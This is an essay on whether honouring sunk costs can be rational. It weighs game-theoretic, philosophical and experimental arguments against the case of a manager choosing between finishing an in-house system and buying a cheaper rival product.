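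Much of the help people give each other at work depends on what economists call a relational contract. *Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships* explains that outsiders cannot enforce such an agreement because they cannot judge whether each side has kept its promises. The two sides keep to it because the relationship has future value and either of them could end it. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, connect these agreements with the question of why competitors so often fail to copy capabilities they understand well and have strong reasons to adopt. If those capabilities depend on trust that staff have built over years, a rival can't simply copy them, and a manager who damages that trust may find it hard to rebuild.

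Suppose that breaking an agreement brings a one-off gain of G but loses the benefit of cooperation, s, in every later period. If d is the weight a person gives the next period relative to the current one, keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when G is no more than s × d/(1 − d). Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the same condition in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games* and rearrange it to show that d must be at least G/(G + s). In one of their examples, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 10. If one cheats and cooperation then ends, the cheat gains 7 once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation can last only if d is at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

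The manager would gain £150,000 by breaking faith but lose help worth £5,000 a quarter. At a discount factor of 0.95, that help is worth £95,000 in total, so the threat of losing it would not be enough to stop her. The other social costs of switching reduce her gain by £70,000, and avoiding the £20,000 cost of finishing brings it back up to £100,000. This exceeds the value of the help by £5,000, the same margin as before.

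The formula assumes that cancelling the project would break the agreement. But relational contracts are often vague, and her colleagues may think she promised to finish the system when she thinks she promised to do what was best for the department. If they come to agree with her, they have no reason to punish her, and most of the £95,000 disappears. A formal contract would settle what she promised, but colleagues rarely sign one when they agree to give up a weekend to help each other.

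The calculation also assumes she can put a price on everything she might lose. She can work out what it would cost to replace an engineer's help, but she may be unable to say whether £20,000 would make up for an old friend becoming merely polite. If she has no ranking of the two, the calculation has no answer. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) argues that sticking with a past decision can then create stability.

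The formula includes only the help that colleagues might still give, not the weekends they have already given up. If the manager were leaving the organisation next month, d would be close to zero and her colleagues would have almost no help left to withhold. Unless she cared about them for their own sake, the calculation would favour cancelling the project regardless of the work they had already done. Many people would say that she still owed them something.

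## The case that the past counts in its own right

The sense that the manager still owes the engineers something is hard to fit into a calculation about the future. Bass thinks the theory behind such calculations leaves something out, and his main evidence is how people treat promises. Suppose someone makes a promise to a dying friend, who tells nobody before dying. Breaking the promise can't hurt the survivor's reputation, so if breaking it is even slightly more convenient, a comparison of future consequences favours doing so. Yet most people would take a promise like that especially seriously.

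If only the future counts in a decision, someone who has made a promise should do the same thing as someone who hasn't but is otherwise in the same position, as with the two couples driving to a resort.

A defender of the standard theory could reply that the promise-maker has something extra to lose, which is being a person who keeps promises. Bass suspects that this reply is a trick that renames a difference in the past as a difference in consequences. It would also excuse too much, since the couple who drive on to avoid wasting their $100 deposit could say that they value being people who honour sunk costs and would lose this by turning back. Bass concludes that the standard theory is incomplete.

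Promises do seem to show that the past can give someone a reason to act, but a promise gives another person a claim, which a deposit does not. If the manager led the engineers to believe that the department would use their work, they may have a claim on her, but spending the £600,000 does not by itself give anyone a claim. To show that spending matters too, one needs an argument about waste. Walton's *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* discusses an old form of this argument, in which someone who has made sacrifices for a task should continue because the sacrifices would otherwise be wasted. Walton treats it as part of a model of rationality based on commitments, which he offers as an alternative to weighing costs and benefits.

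### Sacrifices that should not be in vain

The philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004) is the best-known modern defence of the argument from waste. Kelly argues that if other people have made large sacrifices for something valuable, one may reasonably prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain. A later act cannot change what they did, but it can determine whether their efforts led to anything. Kelly says that an act that makes those efforts succeed redeems the sacrifices.

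Kelly argues that past sacrifices can matter even when they don't help to predict the future. Kelly's example is someone who already knows how every option will turn out. This person might still choose the option that redeems other people's efforts, out of respect for them.

Kelly's argument gives the manager a reason to finish the system, but also a reason to look for other ways to use the engineers' work. Buying the rival product would give the department the working system the engineers wanted, but their weekends would have contributed nothing to it. If she uses their specification to set up the rival product and their test data to check it, some of their effort will have served its purpose.

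The wish to redeem sacrifices becomes dangerous when redeeming them requires more sacrifices and may fail. Suppose a general cares only about how many soldiers die in vain. One attack has failed, killing 1,000, and another would kill 1,000 more. Stopping leaves 1,000 deaths in vain. Attacking again leaves 2,000 if it fails and none if it succeeds, so it is better on average if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. After 9,000 deaths, another failure would bring the total to 10,000, so any chance above 10 per cent is enough. In general, if P is the sacrifice already made and N is the sacrifice still needed, the chance of success must exceed N/(P + N). This threshold falls as P grows, so the general will accept worse odds after each failure.

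Kelly is not committed to anything like this, because the next 1,000 soldiers' lives matter whether or not the attack succeeds. But the example shows why the wish to redeem the past has to be weighed against other reasons.

### Changing what the past was worth

Antti Kauppinen applies a similar idea to a person's own past. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, he agrees that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but he defines them more narrowly than economists do. He counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing the person does now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them.

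Suppose you have a $120 ticket to see a band called Televisionhead, and someone gives you a ticket to see The Fillers, whom you like better, on the same night. Kauppinen says you should see The Fillers. Using the first ticket would not make buying it a better investment, so the $120 is sunk.

Kauppinen contrasts this with Jerry, a law graduate who once nearly destroyed his life through drinking and drugs. Jerry has job offers from two charities, one that helps immigrants and one that helps young people, many of whom have drug problems. He would be equally happy and do equal good in either job. But if he works with the young people, he can use what he learned from his own addiction, so those years will have contributed to something worthwhile. Kauppinen thinks this is a reason to choose that job, and that it would remain one even if each offer came with a pill that made Jerry forget his past,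 so it doesn't depend on how he would feel.

Kauppinen thinks that how good a past effort was for someone depends partly on later events, especially on whether it helped them achieve something worthwhile. Kauppinen compares this to an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, even someone who knew everything that had happened so far could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on what happened later. Kauppinen also thinks that effort makes success more valuable. In one example, Ellie finds a dinosaur skeleton through months of planning and two weeks of digging, while Florence falls asleep outside a bar in Peru and a stray dog brings her a skeleton bone by bone. Kauppinen thinks Ellie's success is better for her than Florence's is for Florence. Buying a concert ticket takes hardly any effort, so by this reasoning it matters little whether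 the buyer uses it.

Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, gives a numerical example. Ben's years of alcoholism count as −50 in the value of his life. A job at a prestigious law firm would add 50, bringing his total to 0, and a job at a charity like Jerry's would add 30. If the charity job fully redeems the bad years, they no longer count against him, and his total is 30. Liu adds that the charity job would be the wrong choice if it redeemed the past only slightly. On these figures, it has to redeem more than 40 per cent to be the better choice. Nobody can measure that percentage, so Ben could easily talk himself into either job.

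Jerry's case is convincing partly because the two jobs are otherwise equal. It shows that the past can break a tie, but the manager's options differ by £150,000. Also, while finishing the system could improve the life stories of the manager and the engineers, the firm itself has no life story.

Our intuitions about waste may not be reliable either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Cost of Efficiency* describes four studies by Kristine Cho and Clayton Critcher, in which people often rejected a more efficient way to reach a goal because it meant undoing some of what they had done. In some of the studies, they were navigating a virtual space. Taking the longer route doesn't redeem the steps already taken, but people still wanted to avoid feeling that they had wasted them. The appeal of redeeming the past may come partly from the same desire.

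### A useful habit

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick argued that a habit of honouring sunk costs can be useful. The Prindle Institute (2022) explains the idea with a concert. On Friday, you think you ought to go to a concert the next day, but you suspect you won't feel like it. If you know that you hate wasting tickets, you can buy one on Friday to make yourself go. The habit can also help you convince other people. A friend who doubts that you will turn up, but knows that you never waste a ticket, will believe you after seeing that you have bought one.

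Buying early would help somewhat even without the habit, because you would no longer have to pay at the door. You need the habit only if, by Saturday, you would rather stay at home than go for free.

The effect that honouring sunk costs has on other people is more important. If others know that a state never abandons what it has paid for, they can partly predict what it will do from its sunk costs. The engineers may have worked harder because they believed the manager would never abandon a £600,000 investment.

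In *Nozick on Sunk Costs* (1996), David Ramsay Steele objected that Nozick had shown only that the habit of honoring sunk costs is useful, which doesn't make past spending a reason to act. Similarly, a fear of spiders might usefully keep someone out of a shed with a rotten floor without making the spiders any more dangerous. Doody, who describes the same weakness in Nozick's argument, adds that it can still be sensible to use one's own irrationality, for example by buying an expensive gym membership.

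The habit is also crude, because it has to be strong enough to overcome Saturday's reluctance but works the same way whether that reluctance comes from laziness or from a good new reason. If it kept the manager going through a dull winter of testing, it would also push her to finish after a better product had appeared.

Nozick also argued that an act can have symbolic utility, meaning that it can be valuable for what it stands for as well as for what it causes. Someone might finish a boat that their late father left half-built, even though a better one is for sale, because finishing it expresses loyalty to him. This is a good reason to finish the boat, but it would be just as good if the father had spent nothing on it. Abandoning a project can be symbolic too. A manager who cancels her own system may be showing that she cares more about the department than about her pride. Symbolic value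 therefore doesn't generally favor carrying on.

### Keeping a flattering story believable

Doody accepts that people have useful social habits, but he avoids Steele's objection by arguing that we want certain things for their own sake, however we came to want them. He starts by asking why we feel a pull to honour some sunk costs but not others. Someone who buys a ticket to *La Traviata* feels the pull on the night, even if they would rather stay at home. Suppose instead that you have no interest in opera and go to the ticket booth only to change a $1,000 note. The clerk hands you nine $100 notes and, by mistake, a non-refundable ticket that looks like a tenth. Two weeks later, you would rather watch television. You have lost $100, just as the buyer did, but Doody thinks you would feel no pull to go.

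The loss of money therefore can't be what creates the pull to go. Sticking to a plan doesn't explain it either, even though only the buyer ever intended to see the opera. People also buy tickets just to have the option of going if they feel like it. If they don't feel like it on the night, staying at home is what they planned, yet many of them would still feel that they ought to go.

Doody's explanation uses what he calls diachronic misfortune ("diachronic" means over time). You suffer it when your choices lead to an outcome that you consider worse than one you could have reached by choosing differently. The ticket buyer who stays at home suffers it, because they could have stayed at home without buying a ticket and been $100 richer. They may not have been foolish, since a reasonable choice can turn out badly through bad luck. The person the clerk short-changed didn't choose to buy a ticket,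 so staying at home reveals nothing about their choices.

But misfortune alone does not create the pull either. Suppose you rent an expensive raincoat for a camping trip because rain is forecast, and the sky stays clear. You would have been better off not renting it, but you feel no urge to wear it in the sunshine.

According to Doody, the two cases differ in what you can hide from other people. They can't see how much you want to go to the opera, so if you go, they can believe that everything went as you wanted. They can see the weather, so wearing the raincoat only draws attention to the wasted rental. We feel a pull to carry on when stopping would make our misfortune obvious and carrying on would leave us with a believable story in which nothing went wrong. What is believable depends on the audience, so Doody suggests that you might feel some pressure to wear the coat among members of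 a Society for Raincoat Appreciation.

Doody thinks we care about such stories because we depend on cooperation and want others to choose us as teammates. Someone whose preferences keep changing is hard to plan with, and someone who loses bets may have poor judgement. Observers seldom know what information a person had when deciding, so they reasonably treat a bad result as some evidence of a bad decision. Doody also cites research showing that people judge decisions by their results even when they know how the decisions were made.

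Doody cites four studies in which sunk costs had less influence when it was clear that further investment would leave people worse off than if they had never started. He would expect this, because continuing could not hide the loss. But he calls the evidence "scant", and the TV dinner study fits his account less well. Neither choice there could hide the waste, yet some students still preferred to eat the more expensive dinner. Doody could say that wasting $3 makes a slightly better story than wasting $5, but then almost any choice could count as support for his view.

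### When nobody is watching

So far, Doody's view might seem to add nothing to the calculation of social costs, because the manager has already included £60,000 for her reputation. That figure would be zero if nobody could find out that she had dropped the system.

The desire Doody defends would still be there. He compares it to our liking for sweet things, which probably evolved because sugar provides energy. People now enjoy sweetness for its own sake, and it isn't unreasonable to enjoy an artificial sweetener that provides hardly any energy. In the same way, hiding our misfortunes helped us get on with other people, and we came to want to hide them even when it brings no benefit. If so, it is unsurprising that people persist in private as much as in public.

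Doody also gives two reasons why it might be better to want to hide misfortune in private as well as in public. People can't always tell when someone is watching, so anyone who tried to hide misfortune only in public would sometimes get it wrong. People who behave consistently only when they think others can see them are also harder to cooperate with, just as people who lie whenever they can get away with it are harder to trust.

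Doody's view can therefore give the manager a reason to finish even if she is leaving next month and has no reputation left to protect. But that reason depends on her wish to see herself as someone whose choices turn out well, not on what she owes the engineers. Doody says only that this wish can make honouring sunk costs reasonable if other considerations do not outweigh it, and he gives no method for deciding how much it should count.

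She would also find it hard to include this wish in her calculation, because writing down "£20,000 for not having to admit to myself that I chose badly" would itself be an admission. Doody notes that people who know they want to hide a misfortune will struggle to convince themselves that it never happened.

The reason also disappears if the facts become public. Once the whole department knows that a rival product does the same job for half the cost of finishing the system, finishing it would be like wearing the raincoat in the sunshine. So on Doody's account, an organisation can weaken the pull to carry on by making the options easy for everyone to compare.

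### When neither option is better

Another argument for sticking with past choices applies when someone can't compare the options, and so neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. The manager might be in this position if she had to weigh money against an old friend's warmth. One sign of it is that she may be just as undecided after £100 is added to one option, whereas the £100 would make that option better if the two were exactly equal.

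Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) argue in *Choices Without Preferences* that many preferences are incomplete in this way, and that sticking with an earlier choice can then be rational even if that choice was arbitrary. The economist Mandler (2004) had also tried to explain, without assuming that people's preferences change whenever their possessions do, why they keep what they have (*Status quo maintenance reconsidered*).

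To see why sticking with an earlier choice helps, suppose a firm rates suppliers out of ten for price and service, and definitely prefers one supplier to another only if the first is better on both.

| Supplier | Price | Service |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 4 |

The firm starts with supplier A. Supplier B is worse on price but better on service, so the firm has no preference between them and might as well switch. It has no preference between B and C either, so it might then switch to C. But C is worse than A on both price and service. Although each switch was reasonable, the firm has ended up with a supplier it definitely ranks below its original one. Refusing to switch without a definite reason would have prevented this.

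Sher and colleagues tested such policies with computer simulations of traders. Each trader held two goods, scored on two features, and over 50 rounds received offers to swap one of them for another good. Traders who refused every swap that their preferences did not require often finished with better goods than traders who decided such cases at random, and finished with worse goods in only 0.24 per cent of runs. Other traders chose at random at first and then treated their own past choices as precedents. This policy was just as safe if the traders remembered everything, but it did worse than refusing when they had a 10 per cent chance of forgetting each precedent in every round.

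The researchers also asked 470 students to imagine a university mug. One group said on average that they would choose money over the mug if the amount was more than $9.50. Another group, asked the question the other way round, said on average that they would choose the mug if the amount was less than $7.36. Neither group imagined owning the mug, so reluctance to part with it can't explain the gap. One explanation is that people have no settled preference when the amount is between those two figures.

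This argument supports sticking with past choices more than it supports honouring sunk costs. It would apply equally whether the firm had spent £6 or £6 million on supplier A, because what matters is which supplier it has now. It also stops applying once one option is definitely better. If money is all that matters to the manager, she should switch and gain the £150,000. The argument can help her only if she can't compare that gain with something else she would lose by switching.

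### The exploding ticket

Doody himself asks whether these arguments justify honouring sunk costs or only redescribe the behaviour. If opera tickets exploded when nobody used them, anyone who had bought one should go to the opera, but because of the explosion, not because of what they had paid.

The board's loss of trust, like the explosion, would happen in the future, so if the manager finishes the system to avoid it, she is responding to a future cost. To check whether she is also honouring a sunk cost, she can imagine that the board and her colleagues wouldn't mind if she switched. If she would then buy the rival product, the £600,000 is not her reason for finishing the system. Counting social costs can therefore show that carrying on is sensible, but it doesn't show that honouring sunk costs is.

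Doody thinks his own case is different because the connection is closer. We can easily imagine a ticket that doesn't explode, but not someone who buys a ticket, stays at home and suffers no misfortune. He seems right about the misfortune. But his argument depends on the wish to hide it, and someone who bought a ticket in secret has nobody to hide it from except themselves. In that case, the connection is only as strong as their wish to think well of their own choices.

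Doody also has a more general reply. He argues that a fallacy must be both irrational and common, and that honouring sunk costs fails this test whether we define it narrowly or broadly. Narrowly, it means carrying on purely because of the past cost. Doody accepts that nothing he has said shows this to be rational, but he doubts that anyone does it. If we define it broadly enough to include the usual examples, such as the ticket buyer who goes to the opera, people do it all the time, but it is sometimes reasonable. He credits the point about the narrow definition to Kelly. Weatherson reads Kelly in a similar way, as defending actions that people usually describe as honouring sunk costs more than the honouring itself.

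The dilemma overlooks people who make a mistake. Someone may sit through a bad film alone because they think they would lose the ticket money by leaving. They have made the same mistake as the colleague who counted the £600,000 against only one option, and they aren't being loyal to the past or protecting a story about themselves. Such reasoning is irrational and probably common. Even if Doody is right about everyone else, the sunk-cost rule is still useful for correcting this error.

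### Describing the outcomes too finely

Arguments that make persistence rational by adding another thing that people want face a more general difficulty. Standard decision theory requires only that people's preferences be consistent with one another, and almost any preferences are consistent if one describes the outcomes in enough detail.

The philosopher John Broome illustrated this in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) with a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if "staying at home" and "staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering" are different outcomes. If we may always divide outcomes in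 this way, no pattern of choices is inconsistent.

Honoring sunk costs is easy to defend by the same method. Kauppinen points out that you can consistently prefer The Fillers to Televisionhead, yet prefer using the Televisionhead ticket you bought to wasting it and seeing The Fillers. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* makes a similar point about an experiment in which some people stuck with a solution they had worked on, even though another option gave them a better chance of winning money. It suggests they may have been protecting their feeling of competence, in which case their choice served a personal goal. Perhaps it did, but it is hard to think of a choice that could not be defended this way.

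Doody discusses the problem in a footnote that cites Broome, James Dreier and Philip Pettit. He accepts that dividing outcomes finely enough can make anyone's choices consistent, but thinks we may then have to describe the person as caring about things that others find hard to understand. That makes the person harder to predict, and unpredictability is one thing that puts off potential teammates, so an odd enough preference can be consistent and still damage the reputation it was supposed to protect.

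Broome answers that it is rational to prefer one outcome to another only if they differ in some good or bad respect. Kauppinen uses this requirement to explain why the Televisionhead ticket shouldn't count. Using the ticket doesn't make the evening, or the purchase, noticeably better for you. The requirement also helps sort the manager's possible reasons. Losing the board's trust is bad for her however she describes her choice. Being the kind of person who honours sunk costs doesn't seem good in itself. Hiding a mistake may comfort her, but it is bad for the colleagues who will rely on her judgement next time.

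Kelly's reason is harder to dismiss, since it seems better for people's sacrifices to achieve something than to achieve nothing. But the engineers made the sacrifices, so the manager can ask them how much that matters. Someone who was promised something can release the person who promised it, and the engineers might likewise tell her to buy the rival product and let them have their weekends back. If they would rather see the system finished, she still has to decide whether their wish is worth £150,000.

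## Do people lose standing by changing course?

The social costs in the manager's calculation depend on how she expects other people to react. She assumed dropping the system would raise her chance of missing the promotion from 20 to 50 per cent, and that her colleagues would stop helping her. Psychologists have tested reactions like these by telling people about a decision, varying whether the decision maker carried on or stopped, and asking what they thought of that person.

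### Judging a chief executive

Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, reports four online experiments on this question with American adults. Observers might think well of someone who ignores sunk costs, since economists recommend it, or they might take persistence as a sign of competence and commitment.

The first experiment used Arkes and Blumer's story about a plane that radar cannot detect. Umphres analysed 390 people's judgements of a chief executive who knew about a better rival plane and either spent $1 million on development anyway or declined to. The company had already spent either $10 million or nothing.

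When $10 million had already been spent, people rated the chief executive who carried on as more competent than the one who stopped, by 4.08 to 3.46 out of five. When nothing had been spent, they rated the one who declined to go ahead as more competent, by 3.98 to 3.63. Ratings of confidence reversed in the same way. People also rated the chief executive who carried on after spending as warmer, but with nothing spent the difference in warmth was not significant. The pattern was the same whether the chief executive was named John or Jessica.

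Umphres then tried two other settings. In one, 415 people read about Casey, who is ill in bed in a hotel room and bored five minutes into a film. Casey has either paid $19.95 for the film or got it free, and either finishes it or changes the channel. In the other, 400 people read about a governor deciding whether to spend $4 billion on an infrastructure project, loosely based on California's high-speed railway. The state has already spent either $36 billion or nothing, and a new study has shown that technology has drastically reduced demand for the project and created cheaper alternatives. The table gives average competence ratings out of five.

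| Story | Money spent, carried on | Money spent, stopped | Nothing spent, went ahead | Nothing spent, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 | 3.98 |
| Film | 3.30 | 3.07 | 3.19 | 3.45 |
| Infrastructure | 3.62 | 3.11 | 3.08 | 3.96 |

The order reverses in every row. The 0.62-point gap in the plane story is large for a study of this kind. If one person rated a chief executive who carried on and another rated one who stopped, the first would give the higher rating about 70 per cent of the time.

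However, the plane and infrastructure stories have the same flaw as Arkes and Blumer's original, because the same money buys far more when the project is nearly finished. Observers may therefore have given the governor credit for recognising good value rather than for honouring sunk costs.

The film story avoids this problem, because the rest of the film is the same whether or not Casey paid for it. Casey still seemed more competent for finishing a film that had cost money, but by only 0.23 points, a little over a third of the gap in the plane story. The gap in warmth was 0.58 points, even though Casey was alone and nobody else gained from the decision. So a past payment does seem to affect what people think of someone who stops, but the plane story probably exaggerates the effect.

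### Paying for persistence

Because people can give ratings without giving anything up, Umphres also ran an experiment with money. Each of 925 people received 20 cents and chose how much to give a partner, as a reward for how well the partner had played the chief executive in the plane story. They did not know that the partner was fictitious. When the company had already spent $9 million, they gave 34 per cent of the money to a partner who carried on and 27 per cent to one who stopped, or about 7 cents against 5. When it had spent nothing, they gave 25 per cent to a partner who went ahead and 36 per cent to one who declined. Umphres repeated the $9 million version with 622 people and got similar results, with 35 per cent going to a partner who carried on and 29 per cent to one who stopped. People gave more to partners they thought were competent, but whether they thought a partner was warm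 made no difference.

In this version, the partner became chief executive only after the company had spent the $9 million. Observers still rewarded the partner for carrying on. This doesn't fit well with Doody's account of why people carry on, since someone who inherits a project has no bad choice of their own to hide. The observers seem to have thought that finishing was the better decision, whoever had started the project. A new manager who takes over the half-built system therefore can't assume that she can cancel it without losing standing.

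Doody's raincoat example suggests that persistence stops looking good once everyone can see it serves no purpose. But these observers knew a better plane was on sale and still thought more of the chief executive who finished. The story gives no sales figures, so some of them may have expected the plane to earn back its last $1 million. A director who had the manager's own figures, including the £150,000 saving, might be less impressed by persistence.

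### What the £600,000 can predict

If these reactions are typical, the £600,000 helps the manager predict how other people will respond, even though it is irrelevant as a cost. In the plane story, observers showed a 0.35-point preference for the chief executive who declined when the money had not been spent, and a 0.62-point preference for the one who carried on when it had. A manager who ignored the £600,000 might expect her colleagues to admire her for buying the cheaper product, and she would probably be wrong.

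Umphres compared large sums with zero, so the experiments don't show whether the penalty grows with the amount. Colleagues' expectation that she will finish might be nearly as strong after she spends £60,000 as after she spends £600,000.

She can't rely on an educated audience either. In the experiment with money, people who had learned about sunk costs were just as likely as the others to say they would have carried on themselves.

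### Competence and trust

A director deciding on a promotion may care most about the manager's ability, while an engineer deciding whether to give up another weekend may care more about whether the manager keeps her word. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested these two concerns separately. They gave 429 people a similar story in which the development was always 90 per cent done and the chief executive either finished the product or cut the company's losses.

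People gave higher ratings for integrity (4.10 to 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 to 3.35) to the chief executive who finished. Both gaps were about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The gap in ability (4.13 to 3.97) was less than half that size and not quite significant. People also thought that chief executive was funnier, although they had no evidence about humor, so some of the gain in integrity may come from a general good impression that raised their ratings on every trait.

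The small gap in ability is surprising because Umphres found a large gap in competence with nearly the same story. The questions were different, and small changes in wording may matter a lot when people know only a few sentences about someone. This is a reason not to treat the gap in either study as the exact size of the penalty.

Dorison and colleagues then used a trust game to see whether people would act on these impressions. An observer receives a small sum and can send any part of it to another player. The experimenters triple whatever the observer sends, and the other player decides how much to return. The observer loses money unless the other player returns at least a third of the tripled amount. The 602 observers first learned whether the other player had carried on or stopped in the same story. They sent 60 per cent of their money to players who had carried on and 47 per cent to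 players who had stopped. A further experiment suggested that this trust was partly deserved, since people who carried on also returned somewhat more.

The average combines two groups of observers who behaved differently. In the dissertation's analysis of the same experiment, observers who would have carried on themselves sent 66 per cent to players who carried on and 47 per cent to players who stopped. Those who would have stopped sent 44 and 47 per cent respectively, which is no real difference. Observers seem to have placed more trust in people who decided as they would have, but only if they favoured carrying on. Dorison and colleagues later described the evidence for this explanation as inconsistent, so it needs more testing.

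If the explanation is right, the manager would lose trust with colleagues who would have finished the system, but lose little with those who already wanted the rival product. She may misjudge the size of each group from the meeting where she announces the change, because the people who backed the system have the most reason to speak.

### When people respect a change of mind

Other experiments have found that people lose more standing by refusing to change their minds than by changing them. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) began with a real competition in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched to investors. The investors questioned each entrepreneur for two minutes after the pitch and sometimes presented facts that contradicted what the entrepreneur had said. Only 20 of the 84 backed down, but they were more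 likely to reach the final. The published figures imply that 11 of the 20 reached it, compared with 11 of the 64 who held firm.

Entrepreneurs who accept corrections may also have better ideas or better manners, so this comparison alone doesn't show that backing down helped. John and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with 311 people playing investors. A moderator pointed out that an entrepreneur had left labour costs out of his plan, so his profits would be 5 per cent lower than he projected. The entrepreneur then either corrected the figure or insisted that he was right. Participants were keener for him to advance if he corrected it (4.95 versus 3.45 on a seven-point scale). They also thought him more intelligent (5.13 versus 3.97) but less confident (4.50 versus 5.65).

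How people judge a candidate who has changed position depends on the job. In one study, 186 people chose between two candidates, one of whom had changed position in a debate after seeing contrary evidence. That candidate was the choice of 72.9 per cent for the better engineer, but of only 48.9 per cent for the better motivational speaker.

These results need independent confirmation. One of the paper's four authors is Francesca Gino. According to Many Co-Authors, a project by six researchers who have worked with Gino, Harvard University asked in 2023 for four articles she had co-authored to be retracted over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing. John and colleagues have made their data and materials public, so others can check them.

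If the findings hold, they seem to conflict with the experiments on sunk costs, but the situations differ. The entrepreneur had made a factual mistake, and correcting it hurt only his pride, and only a little. He was not abandoning anything that other people had paid for or worked on. The chief executive who finished the plane went ahead despite the facts, but he did not deny them. Observers can dislike both people who deny evidence and people who abandon projects without being inconsistent.

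John and colleagues also found that people thought better of someone who backed down on a factual question, but thought better of someone who held firm on a matter of opinion, perhaps because giving way then looks like losing an argument. The manager's decision has elements of both. She has to withdraw her claim that the in-house system is the best way to get the software, which is out of date given the £150,000 price, and drop a project that people have worked on. She will probably lose less standing if she tells her colleagues the price first, because they can check it for themselves.

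People may also underestimate how much respect they would gain by changing their minds. John and colleagues asked 198 people to imagine either changing or keeping a position after reading evidence against it, and to predict how an observer would rate them. They expected changing to raise their rating for intelligence by 0.65 points out of seven, but when other people rated someone in the same situation, the gain was 1.36. They were more accurate about how much less confident they would seem, predicting a loss of 1.10 points when the actual loss was 0.93. These were imagined changes of mind about a land dispute in Chile, which is very different from cancelling a colleague's project. Still, someone who overlooks half the respect she might gain will overestimate the cost of switching.

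### Consistent leaders and changed positions

In 1980, the organisational researchers Barry Staw and Jerry Ross asked people to rate an administrator whose policy was failing and who either stuck with it or tried one approach after another. The highest ratings went to the administrator who stuck to one policy and eventually succeeded. Consistency and success together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, and Staw and Ross called this bonus a hero effect. Practising managers gave the most credit for consistency, followed by business students and then psychology students.

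The hero effect depends on the outcome, which nobody knows when deciding whether to persist. The manager has a better chance of it than most, since her system would probably work if she finished it. She might get credit for completing a difficult project, at least from people who never learn about the rival product.

People can also make a poor impression by changing their opinions, even when they have no project to abandon. Fritz reviews this research in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*. In a 1979 study, students read the answers a stranger had given to a survey on two occasions. When some answers had changed, the students thought the stranger was weaker, more indecisive, less reliable and a worse leader. They did not know why the stranger's views had changed.

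Tamar Kreps and two colleagues ran fifteen studies to find out which changes of position do the most damage. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one in which nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage and later changed sides. Some of the politicians first gave a moral reason, such as justice, and others a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. People judged those who had started with a moral reason as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support.

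The effect was fairly consistent but not large. In eleven of the fifteen studies, Fritz counts significantly higher hypocrisy ratings for leaders who had begun with a moral position, and the other four studies pointed the same way. These leaders seemed significantly less effective in only five studies, and they received less support in three of the five that measured support. Even people who agreed with the new position tended to see the change as hypocritical.

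People apparently treat a moral position as a commitment. Adams, in *U professor's study illustrates risks for a leader who changes mind*, reports that people regard sticking to a moral view as an obligation and turn against those who don't. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes later experiments that traced part of the effect to surprise. People don't expect others to go against their moral positions, so it seems especially bad when they do.

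Actual elections show a similar difference. Fritz cites the political scientist Margit Tavits, whose study covered 23 democracies over forty years. Voters did not mind when parties changed their policy on practical matters, mainly the economy, but they judged changes on matters of principle more harshly. Elections involve real losses and show reactions over years instead of minutes. But parties choose when to change their policies, often because they are already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effect of the change from that of whatever prompted it.

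How much standing the manager loses may therefore depend on how she first defended the system. If she told the board that it was the cheapest way to get the software, a cheaper product gives her an obvious reason to switch, and nobody has to doubt her sincerity. If she told the engineers that their department owed it to its users to build its own tools, the same switch will look worse. Many managers use moral language because it motivates people. Fradera notes that research on leadership had mostly found benefits in expressing moral positions, and that Kreps and her colleagues were among the first to identify a drawback.

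### Backing down from a threat

Leaders can lose support by backing down from a public commitment, and political scientists call this loss an audience cost. Fearon set out the idea in 1994. It is hard to tell from history whether voters impose this cost, because leaders who expect to lose support avoid making threats they might have to abandon. The crises in which leaders did back down are therefore probably those in which doing so lost them the least support.

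Survey experiments avoid this problem by asking people about imaginary crises. Fritz describes one by Michael Tomz, published in 2007, in which over 1,000 Americans judged leaders who did not carry out their international threats. The respondents disapproved, partly because they thought empty threats harmed their country's reputation and credibility. The manager is in a similar position with the board. She announced that the system would be running by the autumn, and some of the board's disappointment would be about that announcement rather than the software.

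Giving a good reason reduces the penalty for changing course. In an experiment Levendusky and Horowitz published in 2012, a fictional president who explained that backing down from a threat was in the nation's best interest lost significantly less support than one who gave no such explanation. Robison found in 2017 that explanations often softened the reaction to politicians who changed position. The experiment on presidential reversals, which traced some of the difference in penalties to new information, fits the same pattern.

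These studies support the manager's plan to explain to the board what had changed, but not her guess that this would halve her extra risk of losing the promotion. Fritz points out that Levendusky and Horowitz made it clear to participants that backing down had been the right decision. The board would have to judge for itself whether the manager was right to change course, partly from what she told it, and she has an obvious interest in persuading it that she was.

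Explanations helped much less in the studies of moral positions. One politician had supported the death penalty as a matter of justice, then opposed it because courts can never be certain that a convicted person is guilty. Both positions appealed to justice, yet people still judged the politician a hypocrite. The exception was a change that followed a personal experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row. According to Fradera, people remained critical of the hypocrisy but thought the politician more courageous. Adams adds that circumstances outside a leader's control also helped, though less.

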